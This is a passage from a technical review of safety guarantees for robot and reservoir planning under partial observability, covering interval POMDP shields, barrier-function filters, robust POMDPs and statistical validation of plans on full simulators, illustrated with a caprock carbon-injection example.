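The guarantee covers only the beliefs in the tree and assumes that the particle filter has no sampling error. Zhitnikov and Indelman also require bounds on the starting belief and on how far the robot can move, to ensure that safe plans exist as the search converges. The guarantee also depends on the planner's model being right. With the optimistic caprock surrogate, for example, the belief after a quiet test would easily pass the check. Zhitnikov and Indelman make a similar objection to ConstrainedZero, whose network trains on simulated data that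 may differ from reality by an unknown amount.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, argue that a single tree search can't handle both safety and long-term planning well, because avoiding a collision requires much faster reactions than finding a route. They use separate controllers for reaching the goal and gathering information, and a safety filter that changes the controllers' commands as little as possible to keep the belief safe. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment and runs in real time even with beliefs of more than 10,000 dimensions. In hardware tests, a robot that didn't know its starting position located itself by bumping into walls. Conformal prediction extends the safety guarantee from single moments to a finite horizon. The method assumes that the control input enters the equations of motion linearly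 and that the calibration samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new case.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses the surrogate's error directly, though for a robot whose state is visible. Its planner uses an approximate model while the true dynamics are unknown, and aims for the real robot to complete its task with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is an average over planning problems drawn independently from one distribution, so, as with the conformal margins described earlier, the planner can meet the target and still fail often in rare cases. Such an average would give little assurance to an operator with a single, unusual reservoir.

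## Guarantees that cover a whole set of possible models

Most of the planners described so far use a single model and ignore uncertainty about its probabilities. The alternative is to keep every model consistent with the data and accept an action only if it is safe under all of them. The surrogate then doesn't have to be right, as long as the true model is in the set.

### Surrogates that include everything the simulator can do

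The simplest version uses no probabilities. The surrogate returns a set of possible next states and a set of possible sensor readings. Let $f(x,u)$ be the simulator's next state after control $u$, $h(x)$ its sensor reading, and $g(x)$ the surrogate's simplified description of state $x$. The surrogate's sets $F$ and $H$ must satisfy

$$g(f(x,u)) \in F(g(x),u) \quad\text{and}\quad h(x) \in H(g(x))$$

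If both conditions hold for every state and control, every run of the simulator is also a possible run of the surrogate. This is because, at each step, the surrogate could produce the same reading as the simulator, so a controller that acts on readings alone responds in the same way, and the next state is again in the surrogate's set. A controller that is safe in every run of the surrogate is therefore safe in the simulator, provided that every unsafe simulator state also counts as unsafe in the surrogate.

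Requiring safety under every possible model makes the planner cautious. In the caprock example, a quiet test is possible whether the reservoir is sealed or leaky, so the surrogate includes a run in which a quiet test is followed by an injection and a leak. Only walking away is safe in every run. The argument works better for sensor errors with a firm maximum size than for rare missed detections.

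### Learning the sets from failures

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, built such a surrogate for a simulated car that has to stay in its lane. The car measures its heading accurately, but it estimates its offset from the lane centre with a camera and image-processing software that is too complex to design a controller around. The surrogate replaces the camera and software with the range of offsets that the software might report for a given true offset and heading.

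The car starts up to 0.4 metres off centre and must never be more than 1 metre off. Within four seconds, it must also be within 0.3 metres of the centre and almost parallel to the lane. The controller steers by $p_1\theta + p_2\hat{d}$, where $\theta$ is the heading error and $\hat{d}$ the estimated offset. The method starts from a surrogate with a perfect camera and repeats four steps:

1. Find values of $p_1$ and $p_2$ that keep the car safe in the surrogate.
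2. Search the full simulator for conditions in which this controller fails.
3. Collect the camera readings from the failed runs and group similar ones into clusters. For each cluster, fit a linear lower limit and a linear upper limit that enclose all its points.
4. Return to step 1 with the new ranges. Stop when the search finds no failure within a fixed number of attempts.

The first controller had $p_1 = -0.5$ and $p_2 = -0.8$. The search found failures that uniformly random tests had missed. After a few rounds and only 11 failed runs, the method arrived at $p_1 = -3.93$ and $p_2 = -0.63$. The new controller relies much more on the heading, and the search found no failures in it.

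This result does not establish inclusion. An expert supplies the surrogate's dynamics, and the method assumes that they cover the simulator's. The camera's ranges are built to contain every reading from the failed runs, but nobody checks other readings. Outside the clusters, the surrogate's camera has no error, so the surrogate is most optimistic where there are no data. Even inside a cluster, the smallest range that contains 99 errors has a 2% chance of missing the next error from the same source. Ghosh and colleagues say that they do not aim for a guaranteed over-approximation, and that a search without failures doesn't always prove safety. Such a search doesn't give a failure rate either. If 300 random runs had no failures, the failure rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, but the search does not choose its runs at random.

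In a second test, a car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. The failures showed that the neural network misjudged the distance when a broken-down car was nearly the same colour as the cones, which is useful to know whichever controller is used. The final controller ignored distance estimates above 16.5 metres. The surrogate did not include the car behind, so a proof on the surrogate could not have covered rear-end collisions, and only the search in the full simulator tested for them.

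### Confidence intervals for a sensor

If errors are possible but rare, the set of models needs probabilities. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) assumes that the builder knows the transition model exactly but has to estimate the observation model from data. For each state, the builder collects observations known to come from that state and counts how often each one occurs. When the reference is a full simulator, the builder can generate these observations by running it from chosen states.

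Each count gives a Clopper-Pearson interval for the corresponding probability. At 95% confidence, if the true probability equalled the lower limit, a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. If it equalled the upper limit, a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. The model with these intervals is an interval POMDP.

Suppose the caprock operator has seen 90 alarms in 100 tests of leaky reservoirs. The interval for the alarm probability is 0.824 to 0.951, so the test misses between 4.9% and 17.6% of leaks. The optimistic surrogate's value of 0.99 lies outside the interval. With the same prior and false-alarm rate as before, the leak probability after a quiet test lies between

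$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.049}{0.1 \times 0.049 + 0.81} = 0.6\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.1 \times 0.176}{0.1 \times 0.176 + 0.81} = 2.1\%$$

If the limit is 2%, injection passes using the point estimate of 1.22% but fails using the upper end of the interval. If more testing brought the total to 15 misses in 150 tests, the upper end would fall to 1.9% and injection would pass. It also passes with the original 100 tests if the limit applies at the initial belief, where the worst-case failure probability is $0.1 \times 0.176$, or 1.76%.

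So far the false-alarm rate has been known exactly. If the operator instead estimates it from 100 tests of sealed reservoirs, 10 of which gave false alarms, either interval could miss its true value. To keep the total chance of a miss within 5%, the operator can allow each interval a 2.5% chance of missing, which widens both intervals and raises the upper end to about 2.5%. Scarbro and Mangal use the general form of this rule, in which the probability $\lambda$ that all intervals are correct is at least 1 minus the sum of their individual error probabilities.

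This rule allows less error for each interval as the model grows. Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing problem has 16 states and 16 observations, which gives 256 intervals, so a total error of 5% leaves only about 0.02% for each. They report a significance level of 0.05 for their experiments but do not make clear whether it applies to each interval or to all of them together. If it applies to each interval, the rule gives no assurance that all 256 are correct.

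### Tracking every belief the data allow

Each model in the set leads to its own belief after the same actions and observations, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal allow the observation probabilities to take new values within their intervals at every step. This makes the set of beliefs larger, but the shield can update it step by step without storing the whole history.

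The difference appears when test results conflict. Suppose one caprock test raises an alarm and a second does not. If the detection rate is unknown but fixed, the leak probability is at most 15.2%. If the rate may change between tests, the worst case combines a high rate for the first test with a low rate for the second, which raises the maximum to 17.1%.

Computing the exact set is impractical because the division in Bayes' rule gives it an irregular shape, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The shield therefore stores a simpler set that contains it, with a lowest and a highest probability for each state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, it updates these limits by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear expression under linear constraints:

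1. **Prediction.** For any belief $b$ within the old limits, compute $y_{s'} = \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$. This is already linear.
2. **Observation.** Multiply each $y_s$ by the probability $w_s$ of the observation in that state. Both factors can vary, so the product $u_s = y_s w_s$ is not linear. Replace it with four linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. If $y_s$ is at least $L$ and $w_s$ is at least $w^-$, then $(y_s - L)(w_s - w^-) \ge 0$, and multiplying this out gives $u_s \ge w^- y_s + L w_s - L w^-$. The other combinations of limits give the remaining three.
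3. **Normalisation.** Bayes' rule divides each $u_s$ by their sum. Rescale all the variables so that the sum is 1, which makes the problem linear again.
4. **New limits.** For each state, solve one linear program for the highest probability and one for the lowest.

The new limits contain every belief that the data allow, and possibly some that the data rule out. In the caprock example, they are exactly 0.6% and 2.1%. With more states, the limits can combine probabilities that no single model would produce. On the taxiing problem, Scarbro and Mangal compared each action's worst-case safety probability under these limits with the lowest value they found by sampling individual beliefs. The difference averaged about 5 percentage points. Sampling can miss the worst belief, so the limits probably understate the worst-case probability by less than that.

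### The admission rule and its guarantee

The shield starts from a list of safe actions for each state, computed as if the state were visible. An action is on the list for state $s$ if it keeps the system in a safe set with probability at least $\gamma$. When the controller proposes an action, another linear program finds the lowest probability, over all beliefs within the limits, that the action is on the list for the true state. The shield allows the action if this probability is at least $\beta$. In the caprock example, $\beta$ is 0.98 for a 2% limit. The lowest probability that the reservoir is sealed after a quiet test is 0.979, so the shield blocks the injection.

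The guarantee combines two probabilities:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{\text{runs}}\big[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}\big] \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\Big] \ge \lambda$$

The inner probability is over runs of the finished system, and the outer one is over the data used to build it. If many builders each collected their own data, at least a fraction $\lambda$ of them would get a shield that keeps the system safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. The others would get intervals that don't contain the true values, and they couldn't tell this from their data. The guarantee also assumes that the system starts in the safe set and that there is always an action the shield allows.

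The bound falls quickly as runs get longer. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is 36% after 20 steps. To guarantee 99% safety over 20 steps, $\beta$ would have to be 0.9995. Actual safety can be much higher than the bound. In the taxiing problem with $\beta = 0.95$, 66% of runs avoided failure.

### Results on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four problems:

- In TaxiNet, a camera guides an aircraft along a runway. The model has 16 states and 16 observations, and the error rates come from data on a real perception network.
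- In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with 50 states but receives only three different observations.
- In CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, with 82 states and 82 observations.
- In Refuel, a robot must avoid obstacles and running out of fuel, but it observes neither danger directly. The model has 344 states and 29 observations.

They compared the interval shield with four alternatives. The sampled version tracks 500 beliefs instead of limits that contain them all. The single-belief shield uses the point estimates, and the memoryless shield uses only the latest observation. The support-based shield, which Steven Carr and others published in 2023, ignores probabilities and tracks only which states are possible. The table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck because the shield blocked every action, and finished safely:

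| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Sampled | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too slow |

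Each entry covers 200 runs, with observation probabilities drawn at random from the intervals. For the shields with a threshold, the entry shows the one with the fewest failures out of nine, so their failure rates are slightly optimistic.

The interval shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield on TaxiNet and Obstacle. The tradeoff on Obstacle was that it got stuck in four runs out of five. Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on the system, since a taxiing aircraft can stop and wait but a flying one cannot. On CartPole, the choice of shield hardly matters because the observation almost identifies the state.

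Simpler shields often do better if the aim is to finish as many runs safely as possible. With a looser threshold on TaxiNet, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs safely and almost never got stuck, but it failed in 36%. On Refuel, the memoryless shield at its loosest threshold completed 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%. The interval shield's advantage on TaxiNet is also less certain than it appears in the table. In a second set of runs, with intervals of different widths and less favourable observation probabilities, the interval shield's lowest failure rate was 27%, against 29.5% for the single-belief shield. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the single-belief shield got stuck in only 0.5% of those runs.

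The interval shield also needs far more computation. On TaxiNet, a decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the sampled version and about 0.01 for a single belief. Refuel would need at least 688 linear programs per step, each with around 1,400 or more variables. The sampled version runs on all four problems, but it can miss the worst belief, so it comes with no guarantee.

### Shields that use only what is possible

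The support-based shield can be computed from which transitions and observations are possible, without estimating their probabilities. The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability. After action $a$ and observation $o$, a state $s'$ belongs to the new support if $T(s' \mid s,a) > 0$ for some state $s$ in the old one and $Z(o \mid s') > 0$. The shield allows only actions after which the system can still avoid failure with certainty.

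The shield gives the same weight to a state with a probability of one in ten thousand as to one with a probability of a half. In the caprock example, both test results are possible in both kinds of reservoir, so the support never changes, however many quiet tests the operator collects, and the shield never allows injection. Similarly, on TaxiNet the shield blocked almost every run because it could not rule out failure from any support.

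The number of possible supports also grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces this number by dividing the problem into parts and computing a shield for each. Each part includes its own states and any the system can reach from them in one step. Suppose a robot moves one or two cells at a time on a grid of 64 cells. The whole grid has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible supports. A quarter of the grid, with 16 cells of its own and 16 border cells, has about 4.3 billion, and the robot can reach only some of these. Carr and colleagues report that the method keeps a learning agent safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods can handle.

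Dividing the problem reduces computation but does not make the plan less cautious. It works only if the problem splits into parts with few connections between them, which is true of a grid map but may not be true of a reservoir.

### Planning for the worst model

A shield corrects a controller designed without considering the whole set of models, whereas a robust POMDP solver uses the set from the start to search for the policy with the best worst-case result. Latha, Reji and colleagues prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) that this problem is equivalent to solving a game against an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities from within the allowed sets. The equivalence also holds when the sensor model is uncertain, if each state of the game includes the current reading.

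From this, they derive that deciding whether some policy avoids unsafe states in every possible run can take exponential time. Deciding whether some policy stays safe forever with at least a given probability, such as 99%, is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question for every model. A chance constraint with a finite horizon is decidable because there are only finitely many histories, but their number grows exponentially with the horizon.

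Existing algorithms for robust POMDPs mostly maximise reward, and Latha and colleagues know of no earlier work on robust POMDPs with logical requirements such as safety. These algorithms would have to treat safety as a penalty, with the difficulties described at the start. Some methods also need a list of the corners of each set of probabilities, and a set defined by intervals for 16 outcomes can have more than 10,000 corners.

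The extra caution arises because, in the version that Latha and colleagues study, the opponent chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately and can change them at every step. Even if a fault's permeability is unknown but fixed, the opponent can make it high one year and low the next. The resulting policy prepares for combinations that cannot occur, so it may reject plans that are safe under every possible permeability.

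Robust planning can cover errors in the transition model, while the interval shield assumes that model is exact. Scarbro and Mangal suggest accounting for such errors by lowering $\gamma$. If the surrogate's probability for every set of next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, $\gamma$ falls by at most $\varepsilon$. The limits on the belief would also have to be wider, because the belief update uses the transition model too.

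### Safety filters that cover many states under one model

Vahs and colleagues' safety filter looks similar, because it protects thousands of simulated states at once, but all of them come from a single model. The filter works between two measurements, and $h(x)$ gives the distance of state $x$ from the unsafe region, with negative values inside it:

1. For each of the $N$ particles in the belief, record the lowest value of $h$ since the last measurement.
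2. Keep the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ particles whose lowest values are highest.
3. Find the control closest to the proposed one that keeps all these particles out of the unsafe region. For this, each particle has a control barrier function, a condition on the control that becomes stricter as the particle approaches the boundary.

If the true state is one more draw from the same distribution as the particles, it stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least $1-\delta$. Over $M$ measurements, it stays safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^M$.

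This bound shrinks in the same way as the interval shield's. The robot that locates itself by bumping into walls takes five measurements per second in simulated runs of up to 10 seconds. Vahs and colleagues had to set $\delta$ to 0.1 because the robot would not move with a smaller value. The bound for 50 measurements is therefore 0.5%, although the robot stayed out of the unsafe region in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the other settings.

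To guarantee safety with probability $1-\delta_a$ over the whole run, the builder should set $\delta = 1-(1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$. For a 99% guarantee over $M = 50$ measurements, $\delta$ is 0.0002, and the filter needs about 5,000 particles. The published formula, $1-\delta_a^{1/M}$, must be a misprint, because it would give $\delta = 0.088$ and guarantee safety with a probability of only 1%.

On the real robot, the filter ran 50 times per second with 8,000 particles. The filter can be too conservative for a robot to finish its task. In a task where the robot locates itself by its distance from an antenna, the filter and a simple goal-seeking controller kept the robot safe in 98% of runs, but the robot reached the goal safely in only 5%. Adding the controller that gathers information raised the rate of safely reaching the goal to 95%.

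The guarantee assumes that the particles are independent draws from the true belief, so it does not cover a wrong sensor model. With the optimistic caprock surrogate, only about one particle in 800 would be leaky after a quiet test, and the filter would ignore it at $\delta = 0.01$. The proof for the whole run also assumes that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. That assumption fails whenever a measurement indicates danger, such as a caprock alarm that raises the leak probability from 10% to 50%.

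### Changes between data and deployment

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change. A new controller may visit different states, while each state still produces the same observations with the same probabilities. Or those probabilities may themselves change, for example because of fog or a worn sensor. In the table, "yes" means that a method's safety argument still applies after the change:

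| Change | Ranges learned from failures | Interval shield | Support-based shield | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new controller visits other states | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An error rate moves within its interval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An error rate leaves its interval | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A reading occurs that never appeared in the data | No | Yes, if rare | No | No |
| Errors repeat from one reading to the next | Yes | No | Yes | No |

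A robust policy built from the same intervals behaves like the interval shield. The ranges learned from failures hold up in three rows only if they initially contained every possible error, which the method does not ensure. The interval shield can cover a new reading because the upper limit of an interval is always above zero. For an observation that occurred in none of 100 examples, that limit is 3.6%.

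Shields based on conformal prediction are more sensitive to a change of controller. They block any action that is unsafe in at least one state in a prediction set, and a new controller that often visits difficult states can lower the coverage of these sets. Even without such a change, the conformal shield that Scarbro and Mangal tested on simulated taxiing data was very cautious at its highest confidence level. With it, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck, compared with 32% and 46% with the interval shield.

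The "yes" for the interval shield in the first row depends on how finely the model divides the states. The CartPole model divides each of its four variables into only three bins. If camera errors are more common at one edge of a bin and the controller stays near that edge, the error rate will be higher than the builder measured, even though the camera hasn't changed.

The width of the intervals reflects how much data the builder collected and doesn't account for how much the world might change. With 9,000 alarms in 10,000 leaky tests, the interval for the alarm probability narrows to between 89.4% and 90.6%, and the interval for the leak probability after a quiet test narrows to between 1.15% and 1.29%. If the sensor then degrades and detects only 80% of leaks, the true leak probability after a quiet test is 2.4%. The original alarm interval, from 100 tests, did not include 80% either, but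 it came much closer. A builder who expects the sensor to change has to use knowledge of the sensor to decide how much to widen the intervals, because the labelled data cannot provide that amount.

Repeated errors are easy to overlook because each individual error rate can be correct. The belief update treats each reading as new evidence, but a shadow that causes a camera error in one frame will probably cause the same error in the next. Suppose the caprock operator runs two tests that always give the same result because they share a flaw. After two quiet results, the interval method based on the original 100 tests gives a leak probability of at most 0.42%. The second test added no information, so the true probability is still 1.22%.

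## Checking the finished plan on the full simulator

The bounds and shields described so far depend on measured errors, intervals or calibrated margins. Running the finished policy on the full simulator measures its failure rate directly, and Wang and colleagues recommend such a check before anyone carries out a plan made on a surrogate. One way to do it is:

1. Freeze the policy. For an online planner, this means the whole program, including the network weights, the search time and the software that updates the belief.
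2. Fix the number of runs in advance.
3. For each run, draw a new hidden state from the starting belief.
4. Let the full simulator produce every transition and observation. The policy receives only the observations and chooses the actions.
5. Count a failure if the run enters the unsafe set before the horizon. Count a crashed simulation as a failure too, unless the cause clearly has nothing to do with the plan, because simulators often crash under extreme conditions.
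6. Keep these runs out of all later training and tuning.

The policy is fixed before the runs begin, so the selection effect that inflates a planner's own estimates can't distort the result, but a wrong starting belief can. Suppose the caprock operator has seen a quiet test and wants to check the decision to inject. If the operator draws reservoirs from the optimistic surrogate's belief, only 0.12% of them leak, and 299 runs of the full simulator have a 69% chance of showing no failure. With the correct belief, 1.22% leak and that chance falls to 2.6%.

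The operator can avoid this by drawing reservoirs from the belief held before the test, letting the full simulator produce the test results, and keeping only the runs with a quiet result. That works for a single test, but almost no simulated run would match a long record of precise measurements, so the operator would then have to update the belief with the full model instead.

### How many runs a limit needs

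If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To support a limit $\Delta$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $p = \Delta$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\Delta)}$$

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 runs. At one hour per run, they take one machine twelve and a half days, or 100 machines about three hours. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 runs, or 125 days on one machine. A check that allows some failures needs more runs:

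| Failures allowed | Runs for a 1% limit | Runs for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The operator has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 1% of cases, and the operator plans 299 runs but extends the check to 473 if one fails. The chance of wrongly passing the policy rises from 5% to 7.6%.

A policy needs to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a 74% chance. Allowing a few failures gives a good policy a better chance of passing, but the test then needs more runs.

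Moss and colleagues report a failure probability of 0.01 ± 0.01 over 100 episodes for their planner on the localisation task. One failure in 100 runs gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the failure probability at 95% confidence, so the result is consistent with the 1% limit but doesn't establish that the planner meets it. The figure after the ± sign is a standard error, which is misleading when failures are rare. For collision avoidance they report 0.00 ± 0.00, but 100 runs without a failure still allow a failure probability of up to 3%. Five failures in 100 carbon storage runs allow up to about 10%, twice the limit in that task.

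### Correcting many surrogate runs with a few full runs

The operator can get more information from each full run by repeating it on the surrogate with the same hidden state, policy and random numbers. Let $f_i$ be 1 if run $i$ fails on the full simulator and 0 if not, and let $\hat{f}_i$ be the same for the surrogate. With $n$ paired runs and $N$ additional surrogate runs, the corrected failure rate is

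$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{f}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i - \hat{f}_i\right)$$

The first term is the surrogate's failure rate and the second corrects its bias. The multilevel planner described earlier uses the same idea during the search.

Suppose the policy fails in 0.8% of a very large number of surrogate runs. In 500 paired runs, the full simulator alone fails twice and the surrogate alone fails once. The correction is $(2-1)/500$, or 0.2%, so the corrected estimate is 1.0%. Its standard error depends on how often the two models disagree:

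$$\sqrt{\frac{3/500 - 0.002^2}{500}} = 0.35\%$$

With 500 full runs alone, an estimated failure rate of 1% would have a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Matching the precision of the paired runs would take about 825 full runs. Even so, the paired result doesn't show that the plan meets a 1% limit, because the estimate is at the limit before the operator adds any margin.

This standard error is unreliable when disagreements are very rare. If the models agreed in all 500 pairs, the formula would give zero, but the plan could still fail on the full simulator alone in up to 0.6% of cases. The operator should add that 0.6% to the surrogate's 0.8%.

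In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of correction to a simulator, using trials on a real robot arm in place of full-simulator runs. They also compute confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. In one test, a policy trained to pick up a tomato had to handle about 120 different objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulated objects, the confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed about a quarter fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone would have needed for an equally narrow interval.

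Pairing helps little when the surrogate can't predict which runs will fail. For a second policy, Badithela and colleagues placed the objects at four starting positions, one of them harder than the rest. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59, and the method saved about a fifth of the trials. When they left out the hard position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulated scores evidently reflected the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but did not predict the remaining failures.

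Pairing can even make the estimate worse. Suppose the full simulator fails in 1% of runs and the surrogate in 0.8%, but never in the same ones. They then disagree in 1.8% of runs, and the standard error with 500 pairs is 0.6%, compared with 0.44% without the surrogate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prevent this by multiplying the surrogate's results by a weight $\beta$. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

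$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. This is never larger than the variance from full runs alone. In the example with three disagreements, the correlation is 0.67, and the best weight lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.35% to 0.33%. In the example without shared failures, the correlation is almost zero, so the weight is too, and the standard error stays at 0.44%.

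Luo and colleagues also train a function that predicts the real result from the surrogate's result and features of the scenario. This can raise the correlation, but the pairs used for training can't also be used in the estimate. Their published condition for when training improves the estimate compares the correlations but doesn't account for the pairs used up. If the operator trains on half of the 500 pairs, the correlation must rise from 0.67 to about 0.85 just to match the precision of using all 500 without training.

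The operator should choose the paired cases at random, since pairs from easy cases would understate the correction. Both runs in a pair should also use the same random numbers. Badithela and colleagues used the same seed for the policy in both settings, and averaged the simulation over 20 slightly different starting positions to make its prediction less erratic.

### Finding rare failures

If failures are very rare, most full runs reveal nothing about them. Importance sampling draws conditions that are likely to cause failures more often than they really occur, then gives each run a weight to correct for this. If $p(x)$ is the true density of condition $x$ and $q(x)$ is the density used for sampling, the estimate is

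$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In the caprock example, the operator could simulate leaky reservoirs half of the time instead of a tenth of the time. Each leaky run then gets a weight of $0.1/0.5$, or 0.2. If the operator can also control the randomness of the test, the simulator can produce more missed leaks. The table shows 500 runs of "test, then inject if the test is quiet":

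| Leaky reservoirs | Quiet tests among leaky reservoirs | Expected failures | Weight of each failure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (true rate) | 10% (true rate) | 5 | 1 | 0.44% |
| 50% | 10% | 25 | 0.2 | 0.19% |
| 50% | 50% | 125 | 0.04 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 1.4% |

The last row shows a poor choice of sampling density. There is a 61% chance that all 500 runs succeed, which gives an estimate of zero, and a single failure raises the estimate to 2%. The operator could make this choice by taking the share of leaky reservoirs from an overconfident belief. The simple formula for runs without failures doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the conditions occur at their true rates.

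In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) apply the method to systems that act over many steps. The conditions are random disturbances to the motion, the sensor readings or the controller, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. These products can vary enormously when runs are long, so a poor sampling density quickly makes the estimate unreliable. Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance based on the current state.

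One test uses a pendulum that a controller must keep upright despite random pushes. The pendulum never fell in 200 ordinary simulations. The network learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning, and 200 simulations with these pushes included falls to both sides. Finding both kinds of fall matters because methods that search for the single most likely failure tend to find only one.

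A surrogate can help choose the sampling density by identifying conditions that seem likely to cause failures. The full simulator then determines whether they do. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes this division of work. An error in the surrogate then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the operator samples from every region where failures can occur.

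The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) explains that a sampling density meets this requirement if it covers every condition the original density allows. The operator can guarantee this coverage by drawing a fixed share of the runs, such as a tenth, at the true rates.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, point out that the usual procedure wastes full runs because it uses some to train the surrogate that guides the sampling and then needs new ones for the estimate. Their method uses every run for both purposes and aims to need hundreds of runs instead of thousands. It keeps mixing in conditions from the original distribution, so it will find an isolated failure region given enough runs, but it might miss one with only a few hundred. Reusing runs is acceptable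 here because they train only the surrogate that guides the sampling, not the policy or the surrogate used for planning.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a surrogate to a small number of runs of the true system and then computes the failure probability on the surrogate. This takes far fewer runs of the true system, but it is riskier because any error in the surrogate's failure region carries over into the estimate.

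### Checking a small model exactly

If the full model has finitely many states and observations, and the builder can write down all their probabilities, a program called a model checker can compute a policy's failure probability without sampling. The policy must be a finite-state controller, like those that Kraske and colleagues analyse. In memory state $m$ it takes action $a_m$, and observation $o$ then moves it to memory state $m'$. Let $x(s,m)$ be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ and memory state $m$. Then

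$$x(s,m) = \sum_{s',o} T(s' \mid s,a_m)\,Z(o \mid s',a_m)\,x(s',m')$$

with $x = 1$ in unsafe states and $x = 0$ where no unsafe state is reachable. There is one linear equation for each combination of state and memory state, so 200 states and 100 memory states give 20,000 equations, which a computer can solve easily.

Finding a good controller is undecidable, even though checking each one is tractable. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* proves that if any policy stays safe forever with a probability above a given threshold, some finite-state controller does too. A program could therefore check every controller in order of size and would eventually find a good one if it existed. If none existed, the program would never stop, and no general method can determine when to give up.

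The paper's method, CPLUS, combines the two tasks. A sampling planner suggests actions for particular histories, and a learning algorithm generalises them into a controller. The model checker then tests the controller. If the controller fails, the checker returns a set of unsafe paths, and CPLUS looks for a point on them where the controller and the planner choose different actions. It corrects the controller there and tries again. If there is no such point, CPLUS reports failure.

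In a small example, a robot on a grid had to stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moved right, and the checker found that it would leave the grid. The corrected controller used four memory states to count the robot's moves and stayed safe with probability at least 0.729. A controller that passes the check meets the threshold in the model, even if the planner's suggestions were poor.

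CPLUS works only on small problems so far. In a game where the player must work out which card in a deck has a duplicate, it took almost four minutes to build a controller with 356 memory states for a four-card deck. It found none for five cards within ten minutes. On five random 20-by-20 grids, it found no controller that was safe with probability above 0.5, although another tool found one for four of them. So a safe controller may exist even when CPLUS finds none. The method also slows down as the number of possible observations grows, so it doesn't suit cameras or other detailed sensors. And if the probabilities come from a surrogate, the check proves safety only in the surrogate.

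### When the plan fails the check

The operator should first replay the failed runs on the surrogate with the same hidden states and random numbers. If the runs succeed there, the first step at which the surrogate differs from the full simulator shows where it needs more training data. If they fail there too, retraining the surrogate won't help, because it already reproduces the failure. The plan may accept too much risk, or the planner may have underestimated the risk during its search.

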